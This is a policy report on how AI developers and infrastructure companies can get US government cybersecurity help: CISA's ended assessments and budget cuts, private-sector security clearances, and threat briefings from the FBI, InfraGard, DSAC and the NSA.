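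Workload is a more convincing reason than overlap for ending all six, and Geller reports that it prompted the decision. Tatyana Bolton, who heads the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, told Geller that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner". CISA has a point about overlap, since two of the six dealt with resilience and several must have included similar questions, but that would justify merging them rather than ending them all.

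### Healey on market failure

Jason Healey, a cyber policy scholar at Columbia University, argues in a Lawfare article from the end of November that ending the assessments leaves critical infrastructure vulnerable (Healey 2026, *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*). He objects that CISA removed them suddenly and without a replacement, so he evidently does not count the Performance Goals as one. He thinks the government must replace the assessments with "something better", not simply restore them.

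Healey treats the issue as a market failure, in which buyers and sellers left to themselves produce a poor result for society. In an earlier article, *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) pointed out that the US government generally does careful legal and economic analysis before it blocks a merger or breaks up a company. They argued that it had not yet done the same for cybersecurity regulation, and that it needed to understand these market failures before it could write better rules.

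The right replacement for the assessments depends a good deal on the type of failure. One familiar problem is poor information. A utility manager may not know how weak the company's defences are, or how to tell a good security consultant from a bad one. Free assessments by a neutral agency address that directly, and a government scheme to vet private assessors might too.

A company also bears only part of the cost of its own breach. When a pipeline shuts down, drivers and airlines suffer as well as the owner. So the owner may know exactly what is wrong and still spend too little on fixing it. Free advice does little to change this, which may be one reason so few owners acted on CISA's site surveys.

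Frontier AI developers can afford good security advice, but if a foreign government steals a model and uses it for hacking, most of the victims will be other people. A new free assessment would identify weaknesses that a developer's own staff could probably find. It would be more valuable if it drew on something the developer cannot buy, such as classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack AI companies.

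The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued in a public comment in May that cyber insurance is not improving companies' behaviour. Insurers might in principle fix the incentives by charging careful companies less, but if FDD is right, they are unlikely to fill the gap left by the end of CISA's assessments any time soon.

### Staff and budget

Buyouts and budget cuts left CISA with roughly a third fewer people to provide its services in May 2026 than at the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Starks' *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (2026) put the departures at around 1,000 in September. Former officials and industry sources told Axios they worried that CISA was poorly placed to respond to hacking with advanced AI models.

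CISA has begun to recruit again, and by May 2026 its acting director had told staff of plans to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. In January, Gottumukkala had said that CISA wanted a more technically skilled workforce, not a larger one, and that new cybersecurity operators and infrastructure specialists would support owners in every region. These hires could ease the shortage of penetration testers, but the six assessments would not return unless CISA reversed its decision.

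Congress knows little about how the departures have affected particular services. In August, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office to study the cuts (Geller 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). In September, three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess its workforce needs, much as the armed forces do.

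The administration's request for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, would cut CISA's funding by about $386 million, to $2.49 billion. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports about $700 million in programme cuts and a net reduction of about $360 million after transfers and other adjustments. The $386 million covers the whole agency, while the $360 million matches the fall in CISA's main operating account, which AFCEA puts at $2.38 billion for 2026 and $2.02 billion in the request.

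The request would eliminate 867 positions and leave 2,865, but many of CISA's positions were already empty. The agency had only 2,341 employees in February 2026, so on paper it could lose all 867 positions and still hire about 500 people.

Where the cuts would fall matters more to a company seeking help. CISA's regional operations would lose $42 million and 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities strengthen their defences. The agency would also end $45 million in funding for cyber training by its partners and point people to other free resources. But it would add 137 posts that it considers critical and 50 junior coordinators to work with the states. The team that supports CISA's eight sectors, including information technology, would get another $6.6 million.

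### What stops during a government shutdown

CISA's preventive services also depend on Congress passing a budget on time. When it does not, the agency may continue only work that protects life or property from an imminent threat. On February 11, 2026, days before DHS's funding was due to expire, Gottumukkala (2026) said in *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala* that if it lapsed, CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees (38%) at work without pay.

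Those employees would respond to imminent threats, share urgent information about vulnerabilities and staff the agency's operations centre around the clock. They would not write new security guidance. Gottumukkala expected delays to cyber response, security assessments, training and exercises. He explained that most of what CISA does for companies is preventive, and that such work is hard to tie to a specific imminent threat.

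"We will not be able to do proactive vulnerability scanning," he said, according to The Record. He was describing a plan, and CISA may have kept some automated scans running. Even so, a company that uses Cyber Hygiene as its only scanner could lose it with little warning, when attackers know that the agency is short of staff.

The funding did lapse, and by late March the House Committee on Homeland Security was taking testimony from CISA and other parts of DHS on the damage. The committee's Republican majority blamed Senate Democrats in *TSA, Coast Guard, CISA, FEMA Underscore Long-Term Damage* (2026) and described the strain of repeated shutdowns on staff and emergency preparedness. An AI developer can protect itself against such lapses cheaply by also paying for a commercial scanner.

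### The service review

DiMolfetta reported that CISA's October strategy sets out a year-long review, so more services could change in 2027 as the agency works through it. CISA had earlier planned to follow a strategy for its cyber division with an implementation plan 60 days later, including detailed timelines and performance measures, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If the October document is that strategy, the plan is due around the end of December.

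Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, wants the agency to do more for operational technology, such as the industrial control systems in power plants and water works. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he also wants to focus less on broad sectors and more on "crown jewels", the specific systems whose disruption would do the most harm. A large AI data centre might fit the first priority because of its power and cooling equipment, and the second because of the customers that depend on it. Preventing the theft of model weights fits these priorities less well, because a thief can copy a model without disrupting anything.

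The government still offers some free cyber help. In October 2026 it launched a programme for small and rural hospitals, which *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026) describes as among the country's most vulnerable infrastructure organisations. These hospitals qualify mainly because they cannot protect themselves, and a frontier AI developer would struggle to make the same case.

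## How do infrastructure executives get security clearances, and what do clearances let them learn?

An employee of an infrastructure company can get a security clearance without a government job or a classified contract if a federal official nominates them. DHS has sponsored clearances this way since 2006 through its Private Sector Clearance Program, at no charge to the company. The usual level is Secret, the middle of three, which covers information whose release could seriously damage national security.

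People with clearances can hear classified warnings, usually in a government building, but can't repeat them to colleagues without clearances. This is a serious limit for an AI developer, because the engineers who would have to act on a warning probably aren't cleared. In 2024, CISA maintained just 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector.

### From nomination to decision

CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2023) is the most recent detailed account of the process. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) adds some details.

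1. A federal official decides to nominate someone. CISA's protective security advisors can do this, and so can officials at the agency responsible for the company's sector. An executive who wants a clearance should probably start with the local advisor.
2. The official completes DHS Form 9014, which covers the nominee's employer, job, infrastructure sector and citizenship, and explains why the person needs classified information. CISA estimates that this takes ten minutes.
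3. A senior CISA manager approves or rejects the nomination. Only after approval does a security specialist ask for the nominee's Social Security number and date and place of birth, so CISA avoids collecting sensitive details about people it won't sponsor.
4. The nominee fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about matters such as past addresses, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. They also provide fingerprints and authorise a credit check.
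5. Federal investigators check the answers against records and may interview the nominee and people who know them.
6. DHS security officials grant or deny the clearance. A successful nominee signs a nondisclosure agreement.

According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011), a nominee for a clearance had to be a leader of a sector body, a subject matter expert, or an owner, operator or senior company official with the authority to make changes. These criteria favour executives over the engineers who run the systems. DHS could grant an interim clearance after initial checks, while the full investigation continued. If it denied a clearance, it told the applicant in writing how to seek redress.

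The government pays to run the programme, and the only direct burden on the company is its employee's time. In 2023, CISA estimated its cost at about $302,000 a year, or roughly $550 for each nomination it expected. That estimate covers the staff who process the paperwork but not the background investigation.

When a clearance holder changes company, a federal official has to submit Form 9014 again. Officials also use the form for periodic reinvestigations and for changes in clearance level.

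### How many people hold clearances, and how long they wait

The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that CISA had 1,819 active private-sector clearances in 2023, including 256 granted that year, and 1,991 in 2024, including 396 granted that year. If the totals are year-end figures, about 224 clearances became inactive during 2024, some presumably because their holders changed jobs or retired.

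These numbers are small for a national programme. In 2024, CISA had roughly one cleared person for every four organisations enrolled in its Cyber Hygiene scans.

CISA expected about 550 nominations a year in 2023, down from an estimate of 660 in DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program Request Form* (2018). The 550 may include renewals and transfers, so the gap between that figure and the 256 or 396 new clearances does not mean that DHS rejected hundreds of people.

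DHS does not appear to publish waiting times for the programme, but the investigation stage may be getting faster. In June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, said AI was cutting checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official explained that the agency was trying to use AI for very small decisions, which then go to a human, so the claim may apply to parts of an investigation rather than the whole wait.

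Faster checks also won't help a nomination that is waiting for CISA's approval. In 2023, before CISA's staff cuts, the programme had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

A few other agencies also sponsor clearances. The FBI authorised 12 private-sector clearances for sharing cyber threat information in 2023 and 19 in 2024, though investigators were still working on seven of the 19, according to a review by the inspectors general of seven agencies (IC OIG, *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, 2025). Energy Department officials told their inspector general that the department also authorised clearances so that it could share classified cyber threats with companies (DOE OIG, 2026). The department could be a useful sponsor for an AI developer, because NSPM-11 tasks it with helping companies secure leading AI technology.

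### Companies outside the listed sectors

Congress made a broad range of people eligible to apply for clearances. Under 6 U.S.C. § 662 (*Clearances*), the Secretary of Homeland Security must open the application process to appropriate representatives of sector coordinating councils (industry bodies that represent each sector), sector information-sharing organisations, and owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The Secretary must also open it to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate".

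That last phrase opens the programme to people outside the listed sectors. It could cover an employee of a start-up that trains its models in rented data centres and owns no infrastructure, or an academic who studies how to protect model weights. A large developer may qualify without it, since it can probably claim to belong to the information technology sector.

Section 662 requires the Secretary to offer a clearance process, but it does not give anyone a right to a clearance. A federal official still has to nominate the person and justify the request. CISA describes the programme as serving people with a "critical infrastructure mission", so the official would need to explain how clearing an AI company's employee helps protect infrastructure. Companies on the section 9 list go first, so a developer not on the list could wait longer.

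### Personal clearances, the DHS company programme and facility clearances

A personal clearance through DHS covers only the individual who holds it. It does not allow the employer to store classified documents, put classified information on its network or hold classified meetings in its boardroom. The holder normally goes to a secure government room, such as one at an FBI field office, to read or discuss classified information.

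DHS also has a Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program for companies that need classified cyber information but have no classified contract. Its rules are in *DHS CCIPP* (32 CFR 117.22, 2020). DHS decides whose staff are eligible and takes on duties similar to those of a facility security officer, the employee who manages classified security at a defence contractor. The company has to cooperate with DHS's security officials. The program could suit a developer with no one trained as a facility security officer.

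Section 117.22 does not mention storage on a company's premises, so joining the programme may not allow a company to keep classified information on site. The company would need to ask DHS what it may hold, and where. DHS removed the programme from Form 9014 in 2018, but CISA (2023) announced that the programme's nominees would use the form again. DHS does not appear to publish how many companies take part.

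Defence contractors use a different system, the National Industrial Security Program. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program*, it protects classified information that the government releases to contractors, licensees, grantees and certificate holders. A company in this system needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified material on its own premises. A government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance must sponsor the company, normally because the company needs access for a contract.

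The government then examines the company itself for foreign ownership, control or influence. This review could slow down a developer with large foreign investors. Certain senior managers need personal clearances, and the company must appoint a facility security officer. Even then, the government must separately approve the safes, rooms and computers that will hold the classified material.

| | Personal clearance through DHS | DHS programme under 32 CFR 117.22 | Contractor facility clearance |
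|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting infrastructure | Sharing classified cyber information with infrastructure companies | Doing classified work for the government |
| Who starts it | A federal official who nominates the person | DHS, in coordination with other interested agencies | An agency or cleared contractor that sponsors the company |
| Who manages security | The government | DHS, with the company's cooperation | The company's own facility security officer, under government oversight |
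| Classified material on the company's premises | No | Not addressed in section 117.22; the company would need DHS's approval | Yes, in approved rooms and on approved computers |

A facility clearance would give a developer a place to read secret warnings, but it does not entitle the developer to receive them. Agencies release contract material for use on that contract, so a company that runs a model for the military on a classified network may learn nothing from that work about who is trying to steal the weights from its commercial network.

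### A secret warning and staff without clearances

Suppose the FBI invites a developer's security chief, who has a Secret clearance, to a secure room at its local office. She leaves her phone outside. An agent tells her that a foreign intelligence service wants her company's model weights. The agent says the service's hackers have been working from three internet addresses and breaking into technology companies through an unpublished flaw in a common remote-access product, and explains roughly how the United States found out.

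Nobody else on the chief's team has a clearance, so she can't tell them what she heard, and she could face prosecution if she did. She can't email herself notes either. Even entering the three addresses into the company's monitoring software would put classified information on an unclassified network.

The usual solution is an extract that the government has cleared for wider release. Intelligence agencies often write a report in two parts, separated by a "tear line". The text below the line leaves out the source and other sensitive details, so that people with a lower clearance, or none, can read it. The chief should ask for such an extract before she leaves the room. It might treat the four parts of the warning like this:

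| What the chief hears | What an extract might contain | What her engineers could do |
|---|---|---|
| A named intelligence service wants the weights | A general statement that foreign hackers are targeting AI developers | Watch access to the weights more closely |
| The hackers use a flaw in a remote-access product | The product's name and advice to disconnect it | Disconnect it and check whether anyone has used it to get in |
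| They work from three internet addresses | The addresses, and the dates when the hackers used them | Block them and search old logs for connections |
| How the United States found out | Nothing | Nothing, and they don't need to know |

The addresses and the product's name are the most useful parts, and engineers can use both without knowing who is behind the attack. But the government may be reluctant to release them. If few people know that the hackers use a certain address, blocking it could reveal to the hackers that someone has been watching them.

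If the agent can't provide an extract, the chief can still take steps she could justify without the warning, such as bringing forward a planned review of every remote-access product. Abruptly ordering staff to unplug one product would be riskier, since it could tip off an attacker who is already reading the company's messages. She should agree with the agent in advance on what she can do and how she will explain it.

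She could also ask the FBI to brief her lead engineer. The inspectors general report that the FBI sometimes grants company staff short-term access to classified information after a shortened background check. In an emergency, DHS rules let authorised officials disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible, if there is an imminent threat to life or the disclosure is necessary to defend the homeland. An official might decide that the theft of a frontier model meets the second condition, but the chief can't make that decision herself.

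Through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, CISA gave classified threat data to approved commercial providers, which used it to filter their customers' internet traffic. The customers didn't need clearances because they never saw the data. CISA shut the service down in December 2023.

The inspectors general found that CISA shared no classified threat indicators in 2024. Indicators are technical signs of an attack, such as the three addresses in the example. CISA had concluded that the results of using classified indicators did not justify the technology and staff time required. The Departments of War, Energy and the Treasury shared none with companies in 2023 or 2024. Some parts of the Justice Department did share them or gave classified briefings to cleared partners.

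This is a discouraging assessment from the agency that handles most of these clearances, but CISA was judging technical data, not briefings about what attackers want or how they recruit insiders. A clearance can still be useful for those briefings. A security chief who learns that a foreign service is seriously trying to recruit her company's staff may spend her budget very differently, even if she can't tell her team why.

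### Need to know

A clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but under the "need to know" rule, officials must also decide that the person needs a particular piece of it. A cleared executive can't browse everything the government has on Chinese hacking. A Secret clearance also excludes Top Secret material, and the intelligence agencies' own tool for exchanging cyber threat data operates at the Top Secret level.

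The government has the rule because each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak can destroy the source that produced the warning. DHS tries to make the rule workable by keeping a roster of cleared people so it can connect them with information they need.

That is a good reason to have some rule, but this one works badly when officials don't understand a company's business. An analyst might see that a foreign intelligence service is studying software for managing large clusters of AI chips without realising that a particular developer depends on that software. The developer can reduce this risk by telling its government contacts, in general terms, which suppliers and systems matter most to it.

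### Foreign-born staff

Many leading AI researchers were born outside the United States. Naturalised citizens can get a clearance, but non-citizens normally can't. A citizen with close family in China or Russia may face a longer investigation and a greater risk of refusal.

The government worries that a foreign state can put pressure on someone through relatives, money or divided loyalties. Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, bars discrimination by national origin. It also permits limited access for non-citizens with special expertise when an agency has a compelling reason. That exception is tied to specific programmes and contracts, so it would rarely help a non-citizen engineer who only needs to hear a warning. A declassified extract would help more, since the developer can give it to all the staff who need it.

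### Too few cleared engineers

A developer could respond to the shortage by asking for more clearances, but the programme is small and was designed for people with the authority to order changes. CISA granted 55% more clearances in 2024 than in 2023, but its main response has been to share unclassified information. Engineers can receive this information directly, but it leaves out whatever the government can't declassify.

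*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that developers have also begun hiring former intelligence officers. Officials can use Form 9014 to request that an earlier clearance be reinstated, so someone who has recently left government may be easier to clear than an engineer who has never held a clearance.

AI companies may also soon need more clearances because of possible new rules on cryptography research. In December 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the NSA was considering requiring clearances for AI work on cryptography. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of that work. If the NSA went ahead, developers would need clearances for researchers as well as executives, and non-citizens might have to leave those projects.

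### Late and generic warnings

The best recent evidence about the quality of warnings comes from federal agencies that receive them. The Treasury's security operations centre told its inspector general that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers were active. The Treasury also complained that other agencies' cyber intelligence was typically classified, which made it much less useful, and that declassified versions often lacked context. Parts of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act on.

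Companies probably do no better than the Treasury, because they have less access. They can also receive too much information. The Energy Department reported that its industry partners were tired of the number of indicators, many of them poorly described. A developer might get a thousand suspicious addresses without being told which ones matter to an AI company.

In response to these complaints, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that adding context takes research, so fuller warnings will often come later. The Treasury's security centre works with the department's counterintelligence staff to request declassification, and tells recipients where an indicator came from when it can. CISA now scores the unclassified indicators it shares, which lets recipients filter out the weaker ones but doesn't make warnings arrive any sooner.

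The inspectors general concluded that agencies generally shared information with one another in a timely and adequate way. But they counted information as timely if it was available "in real-time or as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning that spent two months in a declassification queue could still qualify as timely. The finding also does not measure how quickly companies receive information.

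Faster declassification would help developers most, because their engineers could use the declassified information without clearances. GAO noted in 2025 that CISA and other agencies had been planning to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held in classified systems. The Commerce and Justice Departments still had trouble with this in 2023 and 2024, and told their inspectors general that agencies had no workable way to move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified systems that needed protecting.

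## What threat briefings do the FBI and intelligence agencies give to companies?

The FBI briefs companies about foreign spies and warns them when it learns that someone is targeting them. An AI developer can get this help from its local FBI field office without critical infrastructure status or a defence contract. The FBI's two membership programmes are more selective, and the NSA offers its free security services only to companies that work with the Department of War.

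No company can force an agency to warn it, and some warnings arrive months after an attack has begun.

### Four kinds of warning

The FBI and intelligence agencies publish some threat information in advisories that anyone can read, including the attackers. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued one about distillation, in which a developer collects a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had targeted. The agencies said the activity began in late 2024, almost two years before the advisory. The largest American developers had already accused Chinese companies of distillation by July, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The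 advisory was probably more useful to smaller developers, who could check their customer lists for the six names.

Agencies send restricted technical bulletins to selected recipients and limit who else may see them. The FBI calls its version a FLASH and makes some of them public. In August 2016, it sent a restricted FLASH to state election offices after hackers broke into a voter database in Illinois. The bulletin listed eight internet addresses so that technical staff could search their own records for the same hackers. It came about five weeks after Illinois noticed the break-in and did not mention that a foreign government might be responsible. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that federal warnings to the states that year contained too little information and did not reach the right people.

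In a sector briefing, officials speak to many companies at once, sometimes in a classified session. In March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, federal agencies met more than 100 companies to share new intelligence on possible Russian cyberattacks and advise them on their defences. The White House issued a general public warning the following week, so the companies had a few days' head start.

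The last kind is a warning to one company. In November 2023, the FBI called a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to say that hackers had probably got into its network. FBI and CISA staff arrived the following Monday. Dragos, a security firm that worked with the utility, found that a Chinese group had been in the network for more than 300 days. The warning was late, but it was by far the most useful of the four kinds because the utility learned of the intrusion and got help within days.

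Each delay starts from when the attack began or when a victim discovered it. The agencies may have learned of some attacks much later, so the delays do not show how long officials withheld what they knew.

### The channels and who may use them

| Channel | Who may use it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI field office and its private sector coordinator | Any company | Active |
| FBI warning to a target or victim | Any company the FBI identifies | Active |
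| InfraGard, the FBI's membership programme for individuals | US citizens who work or have worked in an infrastructure sector and pass an FBI check | Active |
| Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC), the FBI's programme for large companies | For-profit companies with at least $2 billion in annual US revenue, among other conditions | Active |
| NSA cybersecurity services | Companies with a Department of War contract or access to its non-public information | Active |
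| NSA AI Security Center | Partners from industry and research; its focus is defence contractors and national security systems | Active under a new name |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Anyone, for its published material | Established in law; current outreach unclear |
| DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Companies DHS chooses to inform | Established in law; current capacity unclear |

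InfraGard is the only one of these channels that formally requires a link to a listed sector. The requirement applies to the individual, and someone who used to work for a bank or telephone company can meet it.

### FBI field offices and defensive briefings

Each FBI field office has a private sector coordinator, who is the natural first contact for a developer. DSAC's *Field Office Connectivity* describes how coordinators set up meetings between companies and FBI staff and pass on tailored threat information. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that in September 2025 Jason Cromartie, an FBI deputy assistant director, urged companies to build this relationship before an attack so that the FBI can act much faster.

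The coordinator can also help arrange a defensive counterintelligence briefing, in which agents explain how foreign intelligence services approach employees, what those services want and what staff should report. One DSAC member had its senior executives briefed before they travelled to Turkey and China, and was able to adjust its procedures for protecting staff on such trips. According to an FBI page archived in 2021, companies had received more than a thousand briefings on economic espionage.

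These briefings cover threats that CISA's scans cannot detect. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance to get close to an employee, had nearly doubled in a year, according to a summary of a New York Times investigation (IANS, *US AI firms face growing spy threat*, 2026). People with security clearances may be especially attractive targets. In June 2026, the FBI disabled 13 websites that Chinese intelligence had allegedly used to blackmail clearance holders into giving up sensitive information (Magnier, *FBI disables 13 Chinese suspected spying websites targeting US officials*, 2026). A developer that has just obtained clearances for its executives should probably brief them first.

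It is unclear how much time agents now have for this work. Jill Fields, a former FBI employee whose managers moved her to private-sector partnerships in 2025, told KQED that almost all public engagement had stopped by then. In May 2026, however, the FBI said it had formed new partnerships with technology companies, Fox News reported, and Director Kash Patel said it had moved 1,000 agents to field offices.

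A senior Senate Democrat has released FBI data that point to staff moving from cyber and other work to immigration tasks. In an interview for CyberScoop's *The FBI’s cyber chief is using Winter SHIELD to accelerate China prep*, Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, denied moving resources out of the division. He also named faster intelligence sharing with industry as one of his three priorities. His denial covers only his division, and many agents who brief companies about spies work elsewhere in the FBI.

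### InfraGard

InfraGard dates from 1996 and has more than 70 local chapters. Members get FBI bulletins and analysis through a private website, attend presentations and meet local agents. Entry conditions include a check of criminal records and other security databases, according to the FBI's *InfraGard Fact Sheet* (2025). This check is much less extensive than the investigation for a security clearance, and membership gives no access to classified information.

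An engineer at a large AI developer should be able to apply to InfraGard through the information technology sector. Non-citizens can't join, which excludes many AI researchers. InfraGard also has an AI council with members from different sectors.

The FBI and the InfraGard National Members Alliance run a joint webinar series, which served more than 5,000 members in fiscal year 2025, according to the alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The report lists 11 events, including sessions on the water sector, cryptocurrency fraud, active shooters and North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under false identities. The last topic matters to any AI company that hires remotely. One session was about AI in general, but none was advertised as covering the theft of AI models.

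InfraGard is also meant to collect information for the FBI. The alliance describes members as "eyes and ears" for law enforcement, and planned a webinar for early 2026 on how to report tips. This exchange is fair to members if they receive useful warnings in return.

In December 2022, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a hacker was selling the contact details of more than 80,000 InfraGard members. The hacker had applied for membership in the name of a financial company's chief executive, giving the executive's personal details but an email address the hacker controlled. The FBI approved the application. The hacker then used a simple program to copy the member directory, and could message other members as the executive.

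Much of the stolen information was basic, and many records had no email address. The larger danger was impersonation, since a security manager might well trust a message that seemed to come from a fellow member the FBI had vetted. The breach is a good reason for a developer not to post details of its defences on a shared portal, and to confirm any unexpected request by calling a number it already has.

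InfraGard has shrunk since then, from over 80,000 members in May 2022 (SecureWorld, 2022) to over 40,000 in November 2025, according to the FBI. Members may have left, or the FBI may have removed old and doubtful accounts, which would be an improvement.

### The Domestic Security Alliance Council

DSAC is free, like InfraGard, but its members are companies rather than individuals. Members get tailored intelligence from the FBI and DHS, training, and access to security chiefs at other large companies. DSAC has worked with more than 700 companies since 2005.

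Besides meeting the revenue test, a company must have a security team in the United States, at least six months of contact with an FBI field office, and a direct effect on national security or economic stability. The programme office reviews the application, the local coordinator makes a recommendation, and a membership committee votes. In 2026, the committee voted in February, May, August and November. If it keeps that schedule, a developer that first contacted its field office in December 2026 would have to wait until the August 2027 vote.

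The biggest AI developers should meet the revenue test. A start-up with a strong model and few customers would not, even if spies wanted its weights just as much, so it would have to rely on its FBI field office.

### Warnings to a company that spies are targeting

Executive Order 13636, the 2013 order behind the section 9 list, told agencies to write unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and to get those reports to the targets quickly. A target does not have to own critical infrastructure to receive one. Infrastructure companies have an advantage only with classified reports, which the order lets agencies share with infrastructure companies authorised to receive them.

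Intelligence agencies have a firmer duty to warn when someone is in physical danger. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, an agency that learns of a plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person must warn the intended victim, with some exceptions. The directive does not cover plans to steal model weights.

In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's database of cyber victims was incomplete and unreliable, so the FBI could not be sure it had notified every victim.

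Agents sometimes withhold a warning because it could expose the source of their information, or lead a company to dismiss a suspected spy whom they would rather keep watching. Any harm done in the meantime falls on the company, which has no say in the decision because it does not know about it.

Congress is examining a case of this kind at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. US officials reportedly believe that a contact of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *Trump's Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot* (Esposito, 2026) reported that President Trump had not told Huang what intelligence officials had learned. Huang has told House committee leaders that he does not believe the contact was a spy, and China calls the allegation unsubstantiated. In AlterNet's *Congress ignoring biggest question in the Trump pal scandal* (2026), a counterintelligence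 expert asks why the FBI and CIA did not step in.

It can be hard to establish whether the government warned a company about a threat. Nvidia says it did not know that some of its chips were reaching China. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it told Nvidia, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). An AI developer should keep a dated record of every government warning it gets and how it responded.

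### NSA services and other help for defence contractors

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also helps to protect American military networks. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, founded in 2020, offers four free services to companies that have a Department of War contract or access to the department's non-public information:

- Protective DNS stops a company's computers from connecting to internet sites that the NSA considers malicious.
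- Attack surface management looks for weaknesses in the company's internet-facing systems, much as CISA's scans do.
- Threat intelligence collaboration gives the company information drawn from the NSA's own intelligence.
- Continuous autonomous penetration testing uses software to attack the company's internal network and suggest fixes.

The last of these NSA services is the most attractive to an AI developer, because CISA's penetration tests are scarce and its ordinary scans don't reach inside the network. A developer that sells models to the military can apply for it. But the NSA created these services to protect military information, so the developer should ask whether they can also cover the commercial systems that store its model weights.

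The centre also works with technology companies on specific problems. In one case, an official told The Washington Times (2024), the NSA bought a vulnerable device for its experts to study and worked with four industry partners to reduce the risk. Such partnerships suit companies with widely used products, including cloud providers.

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 after one of its studies identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, SecurityWeek reported. By November 2026 it had renamed the unit the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which describes its work as finding weaknesses in AI systems, promoting good security practices and building partnerships with industry, universities and national laboratories. The center does not offer a standard package of services that a developer could order.

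A law enacted in December 2025 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, and to work with outside organisations on it, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The NSA may issue the guidance in classified or unclassified form.

Companies with facility clearances also report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which uses those reports to warn contractors about what foreign buyers and spies are after. The agency identified roughly 2,900 attempts to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. Company reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000 over the same period, so more reporting is unlikely to explain the increase.

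### The counterintelligence center and the DHS intelligence office

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center coordinates counterintelligence across the government and publishes advice for companies. It and the FBI ran a national campaign on trade secret theft that included *The Company Man*, a short film based on a real case. Anyone can use this material, but a company needs the FBI for a briefing or an investigation.

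The DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis shares intelligence with state and local police and, at its discretion, with companies. In July 2025, DHS planned to cut the office from about 1,000 staff to 275, then paused the plan after police groups objected. Congress established both the centre and the office in law, but an administration can shrink them without Congress, so a developer should not build its security plans around either one.

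### How useful the warnings are

The clearest figures come from a 2010 survey by the Government Accountability Office. In it, 98% of industry respondents said they expected timely and usable cyber threat information from the government to a great or moderate extent, but only 27% said they were getting it. The respondents came from infrastructure sectors with established links to federal agencies, so companies without those links probably did worse.

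The agencies now have more ways to share information, but the Treasury's complaints suggest that warnings still arrive late. In November 2026, military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives called the help one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*).

General warnings are the hardest for companies to act on, although they are the easiest for agencies to issue. That same month, US intelligence warned that China was mobilising its government, private companies and citizens to steal AI and chip technology through hacking and honey traps, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). A security chief at an AI developer will already have known this, and needs to know which of her employees or suppliers a foreign service has approached.

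The programmes mostly measure their own activity. InfraGard's alliance counts 10,227 people trained and 54,149 hours of instruction in fiscal year 2025, about five hours each, but not how many companies changed anything as a result. In its 2026 survey, DSAC asks members whether they feel equipped to deal with the threats they face. A more informative measure would be the number of days between the FBI learning of a threat and the target hearing about it. The FBI could calculate that from its own files, if it has fixed the problems its inspector general found.

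Former officials say the effort is too small for the threat. H.R. McMaster, who was national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed the shift of resources to counterterrorism after 2001. In separate testimony, David Feith argued that counterintelligence agencies should follow important technology from government laboratories to private AI companies. Recent executive orders directed the FBI and intelligence agencies to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies, but Defense One notes that AI has no equivalent framework.

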